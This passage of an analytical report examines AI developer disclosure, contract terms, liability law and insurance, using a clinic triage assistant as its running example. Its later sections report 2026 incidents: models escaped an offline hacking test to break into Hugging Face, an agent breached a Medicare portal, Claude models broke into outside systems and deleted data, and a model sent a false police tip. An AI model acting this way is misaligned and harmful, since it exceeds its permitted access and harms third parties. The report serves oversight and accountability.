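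Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard can also target fewer requests and catch fewer harmless ones (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). The company later called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, and that software connected directly to the model would receive a reason for each refusal. According to Fortune, it also warned that the change might cause more harmless requests to be blocked.

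The hidden restriction would probably never have affected a triage assistant. But if developers secretly weaken some answers, a firm that gets a bad answer in testing can't tell whether the model is incapable or the developer has restricted it. The firm might spend weeks rewriting its instructions to solve a problem it can't fix. Disclosing the restriction in one sentence of a 319-page document was better than nothing, and it let outsiders find the restriction within a day, but a notice at the moment the restriction applies would be much better.

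Even with good notices, the firm should run the same set of cases regularly, because some changes will have effects the developer didn't expect. The set has to be fairly large to reveal small declines. If the assistant usually gets 190 out of 200 cases right, chance alone will often move the score by three or more in either direction. A drop to 150 would be obvious, but a fall in true accuracy from 95% to 93% would be very hard to detect.

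### When to stop using it

The clinic should decide, before it begins using the model, what problems would lead it to stop. Gao and colleagues found that downstream developers struggle with this and lacked clear thresholds for when a system needed an update. Collecting user feedback was the least common safety practice in the survey, and about 13% of respondents never did it.

A simple rule could be based on how often nurses overrule the assistant. Suppose they normally do so in 4% of calls, or 20 out of 500 in a week. If they did so 35 times, which would happen by chance in roughly one week in a thousand, the clinic could suspend the assistant while the firm investigated. The cause might be a change in the model, its filters or the firm's instructions, or a flu outbreak that had brought in unusual callers. A detailed change log would let the firm narrow these down in an hour instead of a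 week.

The rule fails if nurses trust the assistant too much to overrule it when it is wrong, so the clinic should also check how a sample of cases ended and ask the firm about failures at other clinics. A clinic that sees one missed heart attack in a year might reasonably put it down to bad luck, but a firm that collected one such report from each of ten clinics would see a pattern.

A government can also force a developer to withdraw a model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it had to disable both models for all customers but that its other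 models would not be affected. It could tell customers little about the reason because the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all users because the government's order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. The government issued the order after seeing a report in which Amazon researchers used certain prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It has an interest in presenting the problem as minor, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison.

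The severity of the problem made no difference to customers. A clinic that depended on Fable 5 for weekend calls would have lost its assistant on a Friday evening with no warning. Opus 4.8 was still available, but the firm could have switched to it safely only if it had already tested the assistant on that model. Any firm that understood the fallback system would have had good reason to test it, because Opus 4.8 was already answering many of its medical questions.

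Customers also had to decide whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild their products on something else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) mentions that unnamed sources had told the outlet a week earlier that the model could return within days, which is weak evidence for such an expensive decision. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, and Anthropic gave them no date.

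The returning model also had a new filter, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this when it announced the model's return. A firm that sells a programming assistant would have needed to test its product again, while the triage firm would have needed only a quick check. If Anthropic had said only that it had improved its safeguards, both firms would have had to repeat all their tests.

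An ordinary model retirement needn't cause an emergency if the developer announces the date early enough. If the triage firm needs three months to test a replacement and the developer gives one month's notice, the firm has to choose between an untested model and no assistant. The notice period is therefore worth checking before buying, if the developer publishes one.

### Small buyers and open-weight models

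Poor disclosure is most expensive for small firms because testing costs about the same however many customers a firm has. If a doctor can write and check 20 cases an hour, the 3,000 heart-attack cases that the triage firm needs for a demanding test would take 150 hours. A firm with 200 clinics can spread this over all of them at less than an hour each, but a firm with one clinic has to charge that clinic for all of it or test less. If 100 firms each ran such a test on triage products built on the same model, they would spend 15,000 hours on very similar work. The developer could save them much of this by testing the model once and publishing the cases and results, though each firm would still have to test its finished product.

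In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 74% of respondents agreed that a lack of money and time made safety work harder, and 83% said the same about a lack of people. One interviewee from a small company said it didn't have a big budget. Another, on a small team, relied on a verbal agreement to keep devices containing sensitive data in the office. Larger companies are more likely to have formal policies and a legal or compliance department that developers can ask.

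Large customers can also learn about a model earlier than small ones. Before Fable 5's launch, the payments company Stripe and other selected customers tried the model on their own work, and Anthropic quoted some of their results in its announcement. The quoted results were very favourable, as one would expect in an announcement. Those customers at least knew what they had tested, whereas a small triage firm couldn't start testing until launch day. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of biology researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry filters. There are good security reasons to restrict this access, but the restriction means that a well-connected laboratory can find out how much the filters reduce the model's performance, while a small firm can't.

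Forrester advises companies to demand that suppliers disclose which models they use, where data goes and what safeguards apply, and to ask important suppliers for a plan covering the next 12 to 24 months. This is sensible for a hospital group that can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a single clinic is more likely to get the standard contract and a link to the developer's website. Public documents would help the clinic more than they would help a large buyer, because the clinic has no other way to get the information.

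A triage firm running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working through the weekend of June 12, and no developer could have redirected its requests or changed its filters. But firms that use open-weight models also lack the protection that comes with a hosted model. They have to choose the filters, measure their error rates, watch for misuse and fix any faults themselves. They therefore need better documentation than customers of a hosted model, but as noted earlier, the model cards that come with open-weight models tend to concentrate on performance. One exception is gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model whose limitations OpenAI stated plainly.

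It is also hard to warn everyone who uses an open-weight model about a flaw found after release. If one firm discovers that a model underrates the seriousness of chest pain in women, it has no list of the other firms that use the model. The developer may not have one either, because anyone can download the weights. The developer of a hosted model could email every customer the same day, but the developer of an open-weight model can only correct the model card and hope that people check it again.

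## Contracts, liability and insurance

Suppose the triage assistant misses a heart attack, the patient sues the software firm, and a court awards $2 million. The firm pays the model's developer $60,000 a year. Under large developers' standard contracts, the firm could usually recover no more than $60,000 from the developer, even if the fault lay in the model. It has taken on the risk of a model that it didn't train and whose test results it may never have seen.

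### What the contracts promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are fairly typical. Anthropic provides its models and their answers "as is", with no warranty that the answers are accurate or suit a particular purpose. Customers have to judge whether an answer is appropriate and whether a person should review it. They must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

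OpenAI promises slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it guaranteed that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, but not that answers would be accurate or that it would fix defects. OpenAI replaced that version in January 2026, but the clauses quoted in *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on the contract archive ConductAtlas, closely follow the old ones.

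The promise about documentation could give a system card some legal force. In an older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the promise covered documentation that OpenAI made publicly available. A customer could have argued that this included the system card, and that a wrong health score in it was a breach of contract. Listing a weakness in the card would have narrowed the promise and so protected OpenAI.

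Google and Mistral also disclaim warranties. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-written summary, describes the main Google Cloud contract, and Google Cloud's *Service Terms* add rules for particular products, including previews. In its *Connectors terms*, which govern one feature, Mistral AI declines to promise that its products suit a customer's purpose. Mistral also limits its liability to 12 months' fees, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*.

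The table compares the other three developers. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. The OpenAI column combines the May 2025 agreement with OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which the company updated in November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Services match their documentation | None |
| Most it will normally pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | For previews, $25,000 or less |
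| Claims against the customer that it covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims against the developer that the customer covers | Those related to the customer's inputs or to forbidden uses | Those related to the customer's applications, inputs and outputs, or to forbidden uses | Those arising from the customer's data and applications, or from forbidden uses |
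| Notice of changes | 30 days before it ends the contract without cause | An email if an update materially reduces what the service can do | 12 months before it ends a service or an important function |

The indemnity in the fourth row could cost the triage firm more than the 12-month cap, because the cap does not apply to it. The assistant is what OpenAI calls a customer application, so if the patient sued OpenAI, the firm might have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, but the symptoms a nurse types are inputs, and Anthropic could argue that the patient's claim relates to them.

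The notice clauses also fit the firm's needs poorly. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer had five business days after OpenAI's email to decide whether to leave, but testing a replacement model can take months. The GPT-4o update might not have triggered an email at all, because a model that has become too ready to agree with nurses hasn't obviously lost any functions. Neither company promises in its notice clauses to tell customers about a newly discovered flaw in a model. OpenAI (2025) handles personal data in a separate addendum, which is the usual place for a duty to report data breaches.

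Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension, even when it suspends the service because the law forbids providing it. A customer that lost access to Fable 5 on the evening of June 12 would therefore have been unlikely to receive compensation under the standard terms.

Some clauses restrict access to information even when a contract passes on responsibility. OpenAI agreed to give customers its latest security audit reports in confidence, on request, once a year. The triage firm could show them to its staff, affiliates, contractors and agents, but not to the clinic. Google Cloud lets a customer run benchmark tests and publish the results if it includes enough detail for others to repeat them, but the customer may not let a third party run the tests. Read literally, this would prevent a small firm without testing staff from hiring a laboratory to do so.

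A firm that buys access to a model through a cloud company can owe duties to the model's developer, even if the two have never dealt with each other. Under Microsoft's *Model specific terms*, a firm that uses xAI's Grok models must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and xAI can enforce it directly. Meta has a similar right to enforce additional terms for some Llama models.

### What has changed since 2023

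In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI for *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), its contribution to the debate over the EU's AI Act. Some people in that debate argued that the law need only regulate companies at the end of the chain, because those companies would demand good information and guarantees from developers. The institute found that all five developers disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and concluded that small customers would lack the bargaining power to change this.

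Anthropic's terms had the broadest indemnity, requiring a business to cover essentially any claim related to its use of the models, even if the business had broken none of the rules. The current indemnity is narrower. Some of the other differences may arise because the 2023 review included general terms of use, while the current documents are business contracts.

Developers have also taken on copyright risk. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes how Anthropic followed Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and others in offering customers an indemnity in late 2023. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data and the content its models generate, if the customer follows responsible practices. So the developer may defend the firm if the triage assistant reproduces a page from a medical textbook, but none of these indemnities covers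 a missed heart attack.

There is a reasonable case for treating copyright risk and injury risk differently, because the first comes largely from how the developer trained the model and the second depends heavily on how a customer uses it. But some medical errors also come from training, which customers can't inspect for either problem. The copyright protection also has gaps, since OpenAI withdraws it when a customer combines the model's output with products from elsewhere, as a triage assistant connected to a records system does.

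The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended safeguards for companies building on other developers' models. It wanted ways for users to report problems, tools for filtering content, standard transparency reports and better documentation. Six months later, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reported that none of six large developers had made the recommended changes. Filtering tools have since become common, and OpenAI lets people report custom versions of ChatGPT that break its rules. The scores in the transparency index suggest that standard reporting has improved much less.

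The newest clauses concern agents. In its November 2026 terms, OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its Dots agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising the agents appropriately. ConductAtlas reports that in October Google extended its ban on "high-risk activities" to AI agents and made customers cover claims from breaches involving agents. Google's cloud contracts have used that term for activities in which a failure could be expected to cause death or injury, so the triage firm should ask whether its product counts as one before signing. Customers may not learn much about such changes from the public record, because in its log of contract changes Google Cloud often notes only that it updated a numbered section.

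### How a warning moves responsibility

A developer's warning can make the deployer responsible for the harm it describes. Suppose a developer publishes a test in which its model missed 23% of heart attacks in women. A clinic that reads this and lets the model handle women's calls without extra checks will have trouble defending itself if a patient sues. If the developer knew the figure and kept it private, the clinic has a much better defence, and the patient has a stronger claim against the developer.

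In a negligence case, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that US courts often consider an industry's customs, but that following them isn't always enough. In 1932, a court held a tugboat owner liable for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

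Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later put the idea into a formula. A precaution is reasonable if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm it removes, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a thorough heart-attack test costs the triage firm $30,000 and would cut the annual chance of a $2 million injury by five percentage points. The test is worth $100,000, so skipping it looks negligent. If it would cut the chance by only one point, it is worth $20,000 and the firm could reasonably skip it. Courts rarely calculate this explicitly. But the firm can't estimate the chance of injury without knowing roughly how often the model fails, and the developer may be the only one that knows.

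Some warnings are too vague to be much use. OpenAI tells customers that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness, but it also publishes health scores and sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise their own professional judgement. A triage firm could argue that deciding how soon a doctor should see someone is not a diagnosis, but that would be risky. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) are more explicit. They ban use in clinical practice or to provide medical advice, and a later version keeps the ban, so the firm would at least know to choose another supplier.

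A general warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help a nurse identify which answers to doubt, and it never reaches the patient. American drug makers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, and an AI developer might similarly argue that warning the software firm is enough. That argument would be stronger if the warning were specific and the firm were free to pass it on.

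Deployers can't always rely on warnings either. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's website chatbot had misinformed them about bereavement fares. The correct policy was elsewhere on the website, but the tribunal saw no reason the passenger should have known to trust one page over another.

Hiding a known defect can also weaken a developer's contractual cap on liability. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's cap has no such written exception, but the contract is governed by California law for most customers outside Europe, and that law does not let a company limit its liability for fraud or wilful injury. A customer would still have to prove what the company knew.

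That is hard without the company's records. After a Tesla with its driver-assistance system switched on killed a woman and injured a man in Florida in 2019, Tesla said it could not find some of the crash data. An expert hired by the claimants recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla one-third responsible, and its share of the damages, including a punitive award, came to about $243 million. Few patients could pay for that kind of investigation, and a hosted model runs on remote servers, so an expert would have no computer at the scene to examine.

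### The EU's new product liability rules

Directive 2024/2853, which EU member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes some of these claims easier. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The patient has to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December. The 1985 directive still governs older ones, although a substantial later modification could bring an old assistant under the new rules.

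The software firm would be the assistant's manufacturer, and the model's developer would probably count as the maker of a component. A component maker is liable if its component made the whole product defective and the manufacturer had agreed to its integration. The patient could claim full compensation from either company, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. If the patient sued only the firm, the firm would have to pay the full award, and the cap could still limit what it recovered from the developer.

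The patient also gets help proving the claim. A record of the call and a cardiologist's opinion that the symptoms were plainly urgent might persuade a court that the claim is plausible. The court can then order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

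Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, even after the defendant has handed over its evidence. The patient then need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court presumes that the defect or link exists unless the defendant proves otherwise.

But a defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal. If the developer never gave the firm its test results, the firm can't produce them and shouldn't be penalised for that. The patient therefore has good reason to sue the developer as well, which is more expensive and may mean suing a foreign company.

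Under the directive, a company can generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the company itself knew, so a developer that skips an obvious test cannot use this defence for a defect the test would have revealed.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Lost business or discrimination alone is not enough. The software firm can't use the directive to recover its own losses from the developer. The clinic is not a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the assistant, so a patient who blames the clinic would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive to help with fault-based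 claims, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Claims in the United States

American claimants can sue for negligence, or argue that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings. Product claims are less certain for software, because the law varies by state and courts have often declined to treat information and ideas as products.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, in an early ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. Claims against Google as an alleged component maker also proceeded, because the mother alleged that it had substantially helped to integrate its model into the app.

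The ruling could matter to the triage firm's patient. Under a common American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a defective product. A developer that only sells access has a better defence than one whose engineers help to design the assistant. But the judge decided only whether the case could continue, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or higher court tested the reasoning.

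Contract terms also matter in claims by users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's design and warnings. That November, OpenAI argued in response that he had misused the product and pointed to its terms of use. But a contract between a developer and a software firm does not normally take away the right to sue from a patient who never agreed to any terms.

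Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that they were at fault, or that the system caused the injury.

The main practical difference from Europe is discovery, the stage at which each side in an American case can demand the other's documents. These can include internal emails and test results that no system card mentions. But a claimant usually has to state a plausible claim before discovery begins, which may be difficult if the developer has published almost nothing.

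### Whether candour lowers a developer's exposure

Kierans and colleagues argue that a careful developer reduces its liability by documenting and disclosing its safety work. Standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US government's standards institute, can influence what a court considers reasonable even though they are voluntary. A developer has evidence of care if it can show that it followed such standards and recorded the reasons for its decisions.

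They support this with examples from other industries, particularly nuclear power. In one study they cite, judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to obtain. The study is useful evidence about record-keeping, but nuclear operators are few and work under close official inspection. The study doesn't show that a software company will face fewer lawsuits if it publishes its failures.

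Disclosure can give claimants evidence against the developer. A published failure rate shows what the developer knew and might persuade a lawyer to take a case that would otherwise look hopeless. US federal courts generally don't let claimants use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but this protection doesn't normally cover a report of what went wrong.

In an invented example, a careful developer that keeps its safety work private faces ten claims a year and loses four. Each claim costs $100,000 to defend and each loss costs another $1 million, so it pays $5 million in total. If it publishes its safety work, it loses only 20% of claims but attracts more of them. It would then pay $4.5 million if it faced 15 claims and $6 million if it faced 20. Publishing saves it money only if the number of claims rises by less than two-thirds.

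Openness could expose a careless developer to more claims and increase the share that succeed, so a voluntary system gives it a good reason to stay quiet. But secrecy protects it less reliably than it seems to, because US discovery and the new EU rules can both bring records out later. Documents that surface in court after a company has denied a problem are likely to do more damage than the same facts in a system card.

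A developer's response to a safety problem matters more than whether it publishes the problem. Suppose a developer finds that its model misses heart attacks in women. If it reports this, warns its customers directly and fixes the model, the record will probably help it. But if it mentions the problem only on page 180 of a report and keeps marketing the model to hospitals, the report gives claimants proof that it knew. A developer may also fear that a jury will hold it to its published safety framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

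### What insurers will cover

A software firm that can't pass its risk back to the developer may try to pass it to an insurer. Older liability policies often didn't mention AI, so insurers and customers could disagree about whether they covered it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

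Insurers worry particularly that one flaw could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the clinics use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The average cost is $10 million in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. The insurer can't tell which case it faces without knowing which model each clinic uses, and a clinic that bought a finished product may not know.

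Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI systems. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and examines test data to estimate how often a system will fall short of an agreed standard. In 2025, the Toronto company Armilla began to offer cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before covering it. Another new company, AIUC, developed a standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against it. All three need evidence much closer to a test report than to a general statement of safety principles.

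Good information about an assistant's error rate can greatly change the price of insurance. Suppose a clinic handles 100 heart-attack calls a year, one missed heart attack in ten leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $500,000. The expected cost is $50,000 a year if the assistant misses 1% of heart attacks and $250,000 if it misses 5%. An insurer that considers the two rates equally likely would need to charge at least $150,000. A clinic that could prove the lower rate might save two-thirds of this, but it would need test results for the finished assistant and a promise that it would be told about changes to the model.

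Large developers have trouble finding enough cover too. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks. The previous month, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. A developer with billions in revenue can pay some claims itself, but a small software firm may go bankrupt. The patient's award would then go unpaid unless the developer is also liable or the clinic has its own insurance.

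Insurers could eventually obtain information that their customers can't. One clinic has little influence over a developer, but an insurer that covers thousands of clinics could refuse to insure products built on models without published error rates, or charge more for them. But an insurer that excludes AI from its policies altogether has no reason to ask for error rates.

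## People and organisations affected without being customers

The software firm and the clinic can do a fair amount to protect themselves from a bad model, such as comparing developers, asking for documents, buying insurance and switching the assistant off. The patient who phones the clinic has none of these options and no contract to negotiate. They can object to a language model judging their symptoms only if the nurse mentions it.

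Not knowing about the assistant also weakens whatever protection the patient has afterwards. A clinic with a faulty assistant at least knows which product to blame, but a patient who thinks a nurse made the decision alone will complain about the nurse and has no reason to consider a claim against the assistant's maker.

### Patients, fraud victims and website owners

Third parties also differ, mainly in who knows they exist. Some are people a deployer makes decisions about, such as the patient or a job applicant ranked by a hiring tool. If the developer discovered that its model underrates heart attacks in women, the clinic could call back every woman the assistant had told to wait, because it has its patients' phone numbers. But the developer doesn't know who the patients are, so its warning would have to reach the clinic through the software firm.

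Other people are harmed when somebody misuses a model. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that ran a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. According to OpenAI, the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other accounts posed as law firms and impersonated real attorneys to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud. OpenAI could see the scammers' accounts, but a developer will seldom know the victims' names, so it can seldom warn them directly. The model's error rates would not help these victims, but a description of the scam could help a bank or dating site recognise it.

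Organisations can also become third parties when an AI agent enters or uses their computer systems. They are often the easiest third parties to warn, because the agent's records show where it went, and they can usually act on the warning by fixing the vulnerability or changing their passwords. Many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 are of this kind, partly because a break-in leaves traces on two companies' computers. Patients and fraud victims may suffer just as much, but a misjudged phone call might leave no evidence that anyone would think to look for.

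### Who knew what, and when

The table gives the dates for five cases from 2026.

| What happened | Date of the event | Developer knew | Affected organisation heard from the developer | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, after an alert on July 19 | July 20 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
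| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | July 24 | July 27, for two of the three | July 30 |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | October |

OpenAI's technical report on the first case explains that the company was testing how well its models could hack. The test was supposed to run without internet access, but the models got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.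 Three days later, the two companies compared the stolen passwords each had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and read both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when he revealed the breach that there was no evidence it had seen personal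 information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates for the three incidents in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic added the fourth in its September assessment. The Philadelphia case is smaller and less well documented. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers a tip that a Claude model sent to a police website on unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and called the two months it took to detect and report the problem "unacceptable".

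In the cases with precise dates, much of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident, so faster detection would have helped the affected organisations more than faster notification. Services Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record the incident and at least 29 more to send the email. If it had sent the email within three days of recording the incident, the agency could still have waited 57 days. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact organisations after finding its first three incidents, but at least one of those incidents dated from April. The January incident went unnoticed for at least six months.

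### What the delays cost

Services Australia's portal had a security hole from at least June 19, when the agent used it, until at least September 15, when the agency's staff confirmed that it existed. Anyone else who found the hole in those 88 days could have used it too. Evidence can also be lost during a long delay, since many organisations keep detailed logs for only a few months. Others needed to know as well, because *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other Australian government systems may have been compromised.

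OpenAI also chose a slow way to deliver the news. It emailed a public inbox for reporting security flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The news would probably have travelled faster if OpenAI had told the head of security, "our model broke into your server". In *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's complaint about OpenAI's delay. His complaint is fair for the 83 days, but the Australian public then waited another two weeks while the government investigated and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

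Hugging Face's delay was much shorter, but still expensive. It rebuilt the affected machines, called in outside specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to change their access tokens, which work like passwords. It also tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the requests, so it had to use an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI has a programme that gives security teams access to its models for defensive work, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the two companies had connected their investigations.

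The delay before the break-in may have been the more harmful one. OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not be stopped. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day. The company has since acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. If it had kept the tests off for another week, Hugging Face might have avoided the break-in that weekend.

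Of the organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic reached hadn't detected anything, so they had no reason to change the passwords that the models had taken. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people whose data was in that database are third parties too, and would normally learn of the incident only if the organisation that held it told them.

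The false tip seems to have done very little harm, because the police never acted on it. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or led them to an innocent person, and two months would then have been a very long time to leave it uncorrected.

### The developers' explanations

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The size of that review helps explain the first 54 days, but it explains less about the next 29, when OpenAI's security team already had the incident on record. For Hugging Face, OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood in early July that its agents were communicating with one another, or why this mattered. It also notes that the models were running without its products' safeguards.

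Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but it did, and neither company had noticed. Anthropic first considered this closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it partly withdrew that view, because further analysis suggested the models had played down evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic said its earlier analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

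This trade-off is real, but it affects the explanation of an incident more than the warning. If a stranger has an organisation's passwords, the organisation needs to know that today, but it can wait six weeks to learn why a model took them. Anthropic handled this in roughly the right order. A developer gets the order wrong if it contacts no one until it fully understands the incident.

### Developers that search find more

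Anthropic began its search on July 23 because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days earlier. Without that search, Anthropic would have had no July report and its record would have looked cleaner. Disclosure makes OpenAI's record look worse too, on a larger scale. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure policy in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and had published 19 cases by mid-October. OpenAI rated two of the later cases "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

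A rival that has published no incidents may not have looked for them, and Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how many test runs a developer would need to check to find one. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs out of 141,006. Suppose another developer's models misbehaved at the same rate. If its staff checked 1,000 runs at random, they would have about a 4% chance of finding even one bad run. If they checked 10,000, they would still find none about two times in three, and could truthfully report that they knew of no incidents.

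Victims can't be relied on to notice break-ins themselves. Hugging Face is the only organisation in the table known to have done so, and it has a capable security team. A count of incidents therefore means very little unless the developer also says how many records it searched, how, and over what period. Finding no incidents in 481 million transcripts would be reassuring, but a report of no incidents should hardly change anyone's opinion if the company has never described a search.

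### Agents that do not identify themselves

When a web browser requests a page, it sends the website a short line of text that names the software. An AI agent can send a line that names itself or one that looks like an ordinary browser's. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI, and that 21 have no documented practice of doing so. Some of these 21 may identify themselves anyway, but website owners can't rely on undocumented behaviour.

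A website owner who can't recognise agents can't block them while letting people in, limit how many pages they request, or send them to a separate interface with its own rules. The Philadelphia police, for example, might want to queue tips from AI agents separately from witnesses' tips, but they would need to know which are which. The owner also can't tell which company to complain to. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model scanned about 9,000 targets before it broke into one. The owners of the others would have seen at most a brief, anonymous probe, much like those criminals send all day.

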